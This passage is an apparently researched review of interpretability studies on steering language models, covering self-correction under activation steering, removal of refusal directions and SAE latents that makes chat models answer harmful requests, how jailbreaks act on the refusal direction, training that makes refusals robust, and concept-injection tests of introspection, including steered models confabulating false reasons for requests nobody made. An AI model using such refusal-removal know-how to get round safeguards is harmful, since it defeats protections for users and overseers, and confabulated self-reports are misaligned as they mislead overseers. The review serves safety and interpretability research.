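So far, the evidence for ESR comes from one team and mainly from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. That model dates from December 2024, and the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points out that it was not a frontier model even then and asks for better experiments on larger models. AE Studio has a grant from the UK AI Security Institute to continue the work, which Hodgeson says will include tests on more models.

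Related studies used other kinds of steering on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and mostly found the opposite of ESR. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are not reasoning models but wrote out their reasoning for the test, sometimes invented facts to support the answer researchers had steered them toward. One model, steered toward "yes" on a question about sports, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports similar behavior in two reasoning models whose decisions about using tools were steered. On one benchmark, one form of steering reversed more than 53% of decisions in both models, which then mostly made up support for the new decision or overrode a constraint. The models kept some decisions despite the steering, often after unusually long deliberation.

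These vectors steered the model toward a particular answer instead of an unrelated topic. An argument for the wrong answer can look normal on rereading, unlike instructions for standing with closed eyes in the middle of an explanation of probability. If models restart because of what they reread in their own output, they should restart less often when the steered text fits the question.

The most striking failure to recover appears in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026), which tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ou asked each model for a haiku about, say, a cellphone. To steer the model toward quarks instead, Ou recorded its activations at the end of a prompt for a haiku about a quark and subtracted the part that such activations have in common. Ou then added the rest to the model's activations at several layers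 while it processed the end of the cellphone prompt. The steering stopped before the model wrote its first word.

The models wrote about quarks. In the four models whose haikus Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 answers were about the injected topic, and none recovered. When asked to repeat the request word for word, all six models almost always named the injected topic. Ou then added warnings to the prompt, ranging from a vague remark that something was off to a statement of the true topic. Only 3% to 4% of answers dropped the injected topic, and stating the true topic worked no better than the vague remark. Some models wrote about both topics at once. One of the 7B models explained the contradiction by inventing a user mistake, for example that the user had first asked for one topic and then corrected it to the other. It did this in 8% of its chains of thought after the vague remark and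 in 46% after the prompt stated the true topic.

Ou also tried ordinary steering, adding a contrastive vector while the model wrote. Weak steering left the haiku on the requested topic, and steering strong enough to change the topic usually made the text repetitive. The setting therefore lacked the range in which Llama-3.3-70B recovers, where the text is off topic but still coherent.

The experiments differ partly in what the vector disturbs. McKenzie and colleagues steer the answer as the model writes it and leave the question unchanged. The answer then conflicts with the question, and the model can detect the conflict by reading both. Ou disturbs the model's representation of the question, so the model represents the task as writing a haiku about quarks. In terms of the older theory that people compare an action with an intention, Ou changes the intention, and the action matches it.

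Ou's similar explanation, that the model has no clean reference left to check against, can be at most part of the reason. In one variant, Ou left the request and the warning untouched and disturbed only a neutral instruction that came after them. A 7B model still misquoted the request in seven of eight topic pairs. Its attention to the true topic was two to three times as strong as normal, but blocking that attention didn't change what it wrote. The injected content outweighed the correct information that was still available to the model.

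None of Ou's experiments combined the kind of steering and the kind of question with which McKenzie and colleagues found ESR, so the results don't show that reasoning models lack it. Repeating the original experiment on reasoning models would require a different baseline. These models often write "wait" and reconsider during normal work, so to show ESR, a model would have to restart more often with steering than without it.

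## Do refusals survive when activations are pushed toward compliance?

Early evidence suggested that a single change to a chat model's activations could make it stop refusing harmful requests. Resistance to steering had seemed more likely here than for topics like body positions or quarks, which nobody trains models to avoid. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and often train them further against attempts to get around this.

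### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they calculated a refusal direction:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Without this direction, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refused. With more of it, they refused harmless ones.

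Refusal therefore seemed to work like a switch, with little inside the models to counteract a change. Later layers often make up for part of a missing component (self-repair), but here they didn't restore enough of the signal to keep the models refusing. Llama 2 was a partial exception, staying much safer when its default system prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, came before the request. Words in the context could apparently compensate for some of the missing direction's effect.

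Jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers out of a model, act on the same direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared activations with and without four kinds of jailbreak in three models. All four moved the activations roughly opposite to r. Resetting the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests almost entirely stopped the jailbreaks from working. Changing the activations can therefore simulate many different attacks, which later made it useful for training.

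### What persists

A model that stops refusing in the usual words doesn't necessarily comply. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma-2-9B harmful requests and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. Undisturbed, it declined all of them. When they suppressed SAE latents associated with questions about itself, a classifier based on refusal wording put the refusal rate for those questions at 35%, down from 100%. A language model that judged the full answers found much less change:

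| Answers to questions about itself | Undisturbed | Latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

In a deflection, the model might respond to a demand for its safety guidelines by introducing itself as an open-weights assistant. Judging by the percentages, there were 20 questions, so the shift was five fewer formal refusals, three more deflections and two more answers that were neither. Refusals of harmful requests were less robust, and their rate fell to 55% when the latents for those refusals were suppressed.

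The deflections look like a fallback, but some of these latents may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma was responding to questions about itself. Gemma still declined more than 80% of the time, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when they added a random direction.

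Refusals also differ by subject. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those of dangerous requests, of questions with missing information and of questions that treat the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction, and two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers removed the direction for dangerous requests, the models largely stopped refusing those, but still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The eleven kinds also share a component, and when it was removed, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stopped refusing 70% to 87% of the requests they had refused before. According to later researchers, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*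 (2025) identifies several independent directions that each control refusal, and multidimensional "cones" of such directions.

Refusal likewise doesn't depend on one special set of weights. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two methods to choose small sets of weights in four chat models, then silenced one set at a time. Silencing either set could make the models refuse requests involving hate and crime, although the two sets shared only a small fraction of their weights. Silencing random weights in the same layers did not. The researchers induced refusal but did not test whether it survives when someone tries to turn it off.

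Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* that refusal was easier to turn off than to turn on. They asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying from the answering run at a single token position released the withheld answer every time. In the other direction, copying at one position never produced an explicit refusal, while copying at three positions produced one in 84% of cases. When they told the model to give the wrong answer instead of withholding the right one, copying at a single position worked in both directions.

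This asymmetry makes refusals less likely to persist, because a local disturbance can end the withholding, but a model would need coordinated changes at several positions to restart it. However, most of the evidence comes from models instructed to withhold an answer, and refusals of harmful requests may be easier to restore. Joad and colleagues could make models refuse nearly everything by adding any of their eleven directions. In Liu and colleagues' setting, by contrast, adding or removing the average difference between the two runs barely changed the behavior of Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

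Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared how often older and newer model releases still refused harmful requests after their refusal directions were removed. Across five pairs, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher.

In some models, hardly any refusals survive. Ouro-1.4B is a small looped model that passes its activations through the same layers four times. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, removed one direction, and the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 13%. That is not far above the 5% of harmless requests it refused in the same condition.

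### Three explanations

Suppose that a model refuses when its total refusal signal is above 1, and that the signal comes from two sources, A and B. A researcher removes A, and the model still ends up refusing. With invented numbers, this could happen in three ways:

| Explanation | Undisturbed | A removed, before the first word | A removed, several sentences later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant route: B takes over when A fails | A = 2, B = 0 | B = 1.5, refuses | Has already refused |
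| Incomplete disturbance: B was active all along | A = 2, B = 1.5 | B = 1.5, refuses | Has already refused |
| Renewed detection: B responds to harmful text | A = 2, B = 0 | B = 0, starts to comply | B = 1.5, breaks off and refuses |

The answer ends in a refusal in every case, so researchers have to tell the cases apart by measuring B and checking when the refusal begins. If B was just as active before the disturbance, the disturbance was incomplete. If B rises before the model has written anything, a redundant route has taken over, and forcing B back to its undisturbed value should stop the refusal.

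If the model refuses only after it has started to comply, the likely cause is the text it has already written. An undisturbed copy given the same opening should then also break off. The model could also be reacting again to the harmful request, which is still in its context. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the opening with a harmless one of the same length. The refusal should disappear if it depends on the model's own harmful words and remain if it depends on the request.

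An incomplete disturbance could explain much of the persistence described so far. The refusals that Joad and colleagues couldn't remove with the direction for dangerous requests mostly had other reasons, such as missing information. They relied partly on other directions, which the researchers hadn't changed, so they could continue without the model detecting a problem or activating a dormant mechanism.

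### Refusal features that wake up

There is more direct evidence for redundant routes. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched two models for SAE latents that help to keep them refusing. With these latents off, the models gave harmful answers to many requests that they had previously refused. But most of the latents had been inactive on those requests to begin with. Turning off an inactive latent changes nothing unless something would otherwise turn it on, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the test and left the inactive ones alone:

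| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 861 | 861 |
| Latents in the set | 110 | 2,538 |
| Of these, normally inactive | 77 | 1,656 |
| Harmful answers, whole set off | about 603 | about 284 |
| Harmful answers, inactive latents left alone | 372 | 103 |

Leaving the inactive latents unchanged prevented about 230 harmful answers from Llama and 180 from Gemma. The classifier detected only harmful content, so some of the replies that replaced these answers may have been garbled text rather than refusals. Still, Prakash and colleagues reasonably conclude that some latents stay dormant until others are suppressed, which they compare to the Hydra effect.

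In Llama, though, about 74% of the dormant latents became active on tokens in the system part of the prompt, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, and attention heads bring over information only from earlier positions, so the activations there can't reflect whether the request is harmful. Latents that become active there are responding to the ablation, and their activity may also be a side effect of an unnatural state. The activations on this marker are unusually large, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) excluded it from its analysis as uninformative.

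Gemma's dormant latents are better candidates for a backup. They activated on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of their activity on the opening marker. When Prakash and colleagues amplified them during harmless requests, Gemma first warned that meditation could be harmful and then, at higher values, called it illegal and declined to discuss it. Llama only repeated the word "no".

Even in Gemma, a latent that becomes active when others are switched off may not be detecting damage. The other latents may normally suppress it, so that its activation rises as theirs falls. Prakash and colleagues switched those latents off completely, so we can't tell from their results whether the increase is gradual or is a response triggered by damage.

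*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a small example in which the pressure to comply comes from the prompt, and refusal partly returns when that pressure is weakened inside the model. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the multiple-choice format kept Llama-3.1-8B's probability of refusing below 1%. Ablating the attention heads that promoted an answer, which had been competing with refusal, raised it to about 5%, while ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers left it almost unchanged. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

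### Refusing after starting to comply

A model can detect harm again after losing the signal to refuse only if it still represents the harm. Yeo and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B have separate latents for harm and for refusal, and that the harm latents drive the refusal latents. Suppressing the harm latents weakened the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when random latents were suppressed. A disturbance that removes only the refusal signal could therefore leave the harm latents active, and they might trigger a refusal at a later token.

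But a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Azizi and colleagues took a version of Ouro-1.4B with extra reasoning training and ran it for two passes instead of four, as an operator might do to save money. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as it could after four passes, yet the model gave real help with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%. The later passes evidently help turn recognition of harm into refusal.

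Ordinary models also become less likely to refuse once a harmful answer is under way. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) supplied the openings of harmful answers to 100 requests. The longer the opening, the more often the model continued the harmful answer, which suggests that harmful text does not reliably trigger a new refusal. Xie and colleagues attribute this to safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and cite earlier work in which refusals usually began within the first 20 tokens.

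This differs from the results for off-topic answers in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, where an undisturbed model broke off least often after the shortest opening. A harmful answer does what the user asked, so checking only whether the text fits the question will not detect a problem.

### Training refusals to survive

Developers can make refusals much more persistent. Yu and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was missing for part of the training, and to keep answering harmless ones. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers in tests:

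| Model | Direction removed, original model | Direction removed, ordinary refusal training | Direction removed, new training | Undisturbed, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

After the new training, removing the direction raised the rate of harmful answers by less than three points in Llama, but still by about 15 points in Mistral and 14 in Gemma. The rate at which the models answered harmless requests that merely sound risky fell by at most four points, so the training did not work by making them refuse everything.

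The disturbance still affected the trained Llama model's answers. Asked how to steal someone's identity, the original model called it "a sneaky question" and gave instructions. The trained model also opened playfully, with a joke about a "don't do this" alert, but declined in the next sentence. The opening contained no harmful instructions, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to them. The model may have drawn on the request again, or on an internal pathway that the disturbance didn't affect. Training rewards the refusal either way and doesn't require the model to represent that something has changed its activations.

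Despite this protection, some jailbreaks still worked on the trained model, especially those that got it to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because the harmless requests they used to calculate the direction were too uniform.

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, trains models for both kinds of recovery. It removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training, and some training examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer that the model must abandon. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, it reduced attack success rates by about 95%. A model can therefore learn to refuse after partly complying, though ordinary safety training rarely teaches this.

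Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations in whatever way makes the model behave worst, without singling out the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. Two dimensions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the ordinary model.

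The trained model refused more often than the ordinary one when the researchers removed the direction they had calculated from the ordinary model. But when they removed each model's own direction, the trained model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary model 20.4%. That difference is within the margin of error, so the training gave no clear protection against removal of the model's own direction. The trained model had seemed robust because training had changed its refusal direction, so removing the old one disrupted refusal only partly. A model trained with disturbances to its input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, did better, refusing 38.1%. Yu and colleagues saw a similar order in Llama-3-8B. With the direction removed, it gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests after latent adversarial training and to 36.5% after embedding-level training.

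*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the weakness of refusals in OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to their repetitive openings. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same few words, training concentrates its changes in a few dimensions. When the openings varied more, refusal could occupy more dimensions, which made it harder to remove.

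## Can models report that something has been injected into their activations?

A model that keeps refusing while someone edits its activations may not have detected the edit. The obvious way to find out is to ask it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. Normally nobody can check a model's report about its internal state, because nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey got around this by adding a vector for a known concept to the model's activations, a method called concept injection, and then asking the model whether it noticed anything.

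### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge that it lacks |
| Grounding | The state causes the description, so a different state would change it | A model calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training |
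| Internality | The influence runs inside the model, not through text it has already written | A steered model rereads its own sentences and infers that something is pushing it toward one topic |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before or while describing it | A model begins "I am thinking about", and an injected push toward "love" supplies the next word |

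Lindsey tested the fourth criterion only indirectly, by asking questions that the model can't answer just by naming the injected concept. Injecting "love" makes the word "love" more likely, but it doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought. To answer yes on injected trials and no on the others, the model's answer has to depend on some fact about the concept, though perhaps only that it is out of place.

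### The injected-thought test

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes":

v(word) = a("Tell me about [word]") − average of a("Tell me about [other word]")

where a( ) is the activation at the last token before the model's answer, and the average covers 100 other words.

In the prompt, Lindsey introduces the experimenter as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It ends with the questions "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before these questions and continues while the model answers.

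Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, say yes, and then name the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written the word could infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters". It remarked that this was odd and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Like the self-corrections of steered models, this report could be a reaction to the sentence the model had just written.

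Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials (about 10 of 50) under the best conditions. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 and 4 worked about equally well.

| Injection into Opus 4.1 | What it typically wrote |
|---|---|
| None | It detects no injected thought |
| Weak | The same denial |
| Moderate, best layer | Usually a denial, but a correct report in about 20% of trials |
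| Moderate, later layers | The concept slips into the answer with no report, or the report follows it |
| Strong | The concept takes over, as when "dust" led it to describe a speck of dust, or the text becomes garbled |

The 20% success rate may be a little high because Lindsey chose the best layer and strength after seeing the results. But chance is not a plausible explanation, because none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which puts the true rate of false alarms below about 3%. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. The model may have made up other details, such as that the thought felt intense or artificial.

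Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and both did noticeably better than seven older or smaller Claude models. Among those seven, more capable models did not do consistently better. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. When the helpful-only Opus 4 did this, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also raised many false alarms, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these from the correct reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the circuits behind the reports in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and they also concluded that the ability comes mostly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

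All of these rates are for models that Anthropic released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may not apply to current models.

### Other reasons to say yes

An injection might simply make a model more agreeable or less sure of itself. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often.

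The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about volcanoes, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring them up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

Random vectors were less effective than concept vectors at producing reports. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until a random vector was as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors were about as effective as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the model named words with no discernible pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". It may have detected an injection and guessed its content, which is how Lederman and Mahowald (2026) interpret similar reports in large open models.

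Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. Developers who steer a deployed model don't normally warn it first, so unprompted reports would probably be rarer than the 20% detection rate.

### Telling a thought from a text

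The concept vectors come from activations that a model produces while reading a word. An injection might therefore make the model process its input as though it contained that word.

To test this, Lindsey gave the models an ordinary sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, only at the sentence's tokens. In one run, the model had to give the word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in another, repeat the sentence exactly. For the first task, a grader chose which of ten words was closest to the answer, so chance was 10%. All the models got both tasks right on well more of the 50 sentences than expected by chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was again about two-thirds of the way through.

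So the injected concept and the written sentence remain separately available, and the question determines which one the model uses. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since different attention heads could retrieve the two. The result is also weaker evidence of introspection than the first experiment, because a model that was merely more likely to say "bread" would pass this experiment's first task without recognizing anything about its state. The result was also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

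*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that accept images. Given a picture, the model must name the main visible object, say yes or no to whether a concept was injected, and name the injected concept, all in one answer. If the picture shows a laptop and the injected vector represents an airplane, the model passes only if it says yes, names the airplane as the injected concept, and doesn't name it as the visible object. The researchers tuned the injection layer and strength on 50 concepts and kept another 100 for testing, which avoids the selection problem in Lindsey's 20% figure.

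### Disowning a word

The next experiment comes closest to testing whether a model compares its intended output with its actual output, which is the oldest explanation of how people detect errors. Lindsey again gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude models usually said it was an accident.

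A model could reach this conclusion by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" is an unlikely response, or by consulting what it computed earlier, including its prediction of its next word. To test which it does, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. If the model consults its earlier activations, the injection should make "bread" seem intended.

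| Injection into Opus 4.1 | Effect on how often it disowns the word |
|---|---|
| Matching concept, before the word | Clearly less often, within a range of layers |
| Random other concept, before the word | Control: no comparable drop |
| Matching concept, after the word | No similar drop |

When the matching concept was injected, the model often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for using it. This happened only if the concept was present before the word. Disturbing the activations was not enough by itself, since random concepts did not have the same effect. The written text was identical throughout, so the change in the model's answer must have come from the activations. Many of the Claude models showed the effect, which was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

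It is less clear that the model consults an intention. The injection changes the stored keys and values for the whole sentence. This may give the model a record of planning to say "bread", or it may make the model represent the sentence as related to bread, in which case the word would seem a reasonable response in retrospect. Lindsey allows for possibilities between these two.

In either case, the model fails to detect the injection. It catches the prefilled word when its activations are intact but accepts the word once someone has tampered with them. The reasoning models in Ou's haiku experiments failed in a similar way, by defending a request that nobody had made. Checking output against intention can catch prefilled words, but the check fails if the person who prefilled them can also edit the intention.

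The check also seems to be separate from the ability to report injected thoughts. It responded most to injections slightly past the middle of the model. Injections two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in the other experiments, had no effect on it. Lindsey suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty.

Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than report them. Lindsey told the models to copy out a sentence and either to think or not to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activations represented the concept more strongly when the models were told to think about it, but the representation often stayed above the baseline when they were told not to. In Opus 4.1, it disappeared by the final layer, so the model could represent the concept without any sign of it in the text.

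### A signal that fades before the answer

Lindsey's method counts only what models write, so it would miss a model that registers an injection but still answers no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, does this. They inject a concept vector during a fixed first exchange, then remove it and ask the model about the injection. They begin the model's reply with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

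With a plain description of the procedure, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt. It said that models can in principle introspect, explained how stored keys and values carry information from earlier tokens, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

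They summarize such results as

accuracy = ½ × [P(yes, with injection) + P(no, without injection)]

so that guessing gives 50%. Without the document the accuracy is (0.3 + 99.8)/2 = 50.1%, and with it (39.9 + 99.2)/2 = 69.6%.

The document's argument only partly explains the model's accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested four descriptions of the procedure, pairing each with either no document or one of five. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. When they told the model, wrongly, that they had retrained its weights, accuracy with the introspection document was 84%, higher than with the correct description. The model evidently can't identify what kind of change they made. They also concede that the vague question is an easier test, because the model could answer yes when a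 concept is still prominent in its activations, without detecting that anyone had put it there.

The injection covers layers 21 to 42, but the logit lens shows a signal for "yes" only from around layer 48. In the injected runs, the probability of "yes" approaches 100% between layers 58 and 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three possible reasons, none of which they tested. Training as an assistant may discourage claims of unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the text that models first learn from, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

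Models also almost never reported the pain states that Ferrara injected. Only one comparison showed more reports with the injection than in matched controls, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points. But after training, a model could name the injected state without error.

### How much gets through

A detector of anything unusual could produce a yes, but it couldn't say which concept was there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore injected one of nine concepts, gave the model a numbered list of them in shuffled order, and read the probabilities of the numbers with the logit lens at layer 62. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept i and the predicted concept j:

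I = Σ P(i, j) × log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

The mutual information between the injection and the predictions is zero if the predictions don't depend on the injection, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if they are always right. When the prompt included the correct description, it was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the introspection document. The highest value in any condition was 1.66 bits.

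One bit is what a model would provide if it could sort the concepts into two equal groups and couldn't tell apart the concepts within each group. The predictions behind the 1.05 bits look somewhat like that:

| Concept | Predicted when injected | Predicted on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
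| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Three-quarters of all predictions were "programming" or "truth", so the high scores for those two partly reflect the model's tendency to choose them. The result for "love" is better evidence, because the model chose it eight times as often as usual when it was the injected concept. Injecting "bread" left no usable signal. Information about the injected concept survives in the stored keys and values, but for most concepts it is too weak for the model to name them correctly.

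### Noise and yes-bias

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompting conditions, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points and noise raised it by 0.24. In the one condition where noise had a sizable effect, it added 10.9 points, while concept vectors added 45.1.

With the correct description of the procedure, the probability of "yes" on unrelated questions with certain answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is only weak evidence against a general bias toward "yes", because near-certain answers are hard to move. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82, but the same change in odds would raise a probability of 0.001% only to 0.08%. Questions without a settled answer are more sensitive. The same change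 would raise the probability of "yes" to "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" from 50% to 99%, but questions of this type moved by at most 8 points. A uniform bias toward "yes" therefore can't explain the 39.9%.

A third group of questions had clear answers that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The model's answers to these shifted by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, though not with the introspection document, they shifted more than its answers to the question about injection. This suggests that part of the effect in those conditions is a general tendency for answers the model is unsure of to shift.

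Two larger models also responded to injections, but under different prompts. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy with the introspection document. Llama-3.3-70B, which corrected itself most often in the steering experiments, scored 75.2% without any document and 37.9% with it, because the document led it to answer yes in 97% of the trials with no injection.

The method has not yet worked for a disturbance that matters more for safety. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a direction taken from a version of Qwen that training had made broadly misaligned. On average, this shifted answers by 2 points on the question about injection and by 16.6 points on the questions without settled answers, so they don't count it as detection.

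### Naming without noticing

Several later experiments test only one half of Lindsey's task, naming the injected concept. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought and let the model supply the concept. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected another concept while the model read the question, it named that concept in most trials. This rate is far above the 20% in Lindsey's experiment, but the two aren't comparable because the researchers had already answered the detection question for the model.

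*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports the same kind of test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, models that carry a running state from token to token. After being given the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", Mamba-3 ranked the injected word first for 49 of 101 concepts and Nemotron for 93 of 99. Without the injection, "lightning", for example, ranked below 18,000th in both models. The injected vector was still active during the question, so it may have supplied the word directly.

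Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids supplying the answer, because being more likely to say "lightning" doesn't make the model favor one position over another. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in the prompt and asked the model which position it was. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters beat the 10% expected from guessing, even when the labels were shuffled, but they did no better than chance with random vectors of the same length.

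Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, and Singh and colleagues argue the same on different grounds. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can run injection experiments on, and Shiller thinks those developers now need to show that their models differ from the open-weight ones.

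## What inside the model produces these reports?

Researchers need a model's weights to trace a mechanism inside it, so this work uses the open-weight models whose introspection Shiller doubts. Macar and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers, because tools for analyzing its layers were openly available. The model also did best among open models of similar size on the injected-thought test from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

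Macar and colleagues injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37, about 60% of the way through the model. On average, the model reported an injection in 38% of the trials that contained one and in none of the trials without one. It detected garlic every time but never detected 63 of the concepts, including silk, mirrors and irony. The absence of false alarms depends on details of the prompt, including the number it gives each trial. Macar and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably made the model report apples when nobody had injected that concept.

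### From an injected vector to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked for the layers responsible by replacing the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Layer 45 mattered most, and it was the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it from a run with an injection into one without. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

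They then analyzed the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a very large number of sparse features. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, as SAE latents do, and two groups of them matter for the model's reports.

Gate features push the answer toward "No". The most influential one, in layer 45, activates in ordinary text on the words just before an emphatic no, as in "heck no" or "a resounding NO". It is also strongly active when the model is asked about injected thoughts and there is no injection. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it.

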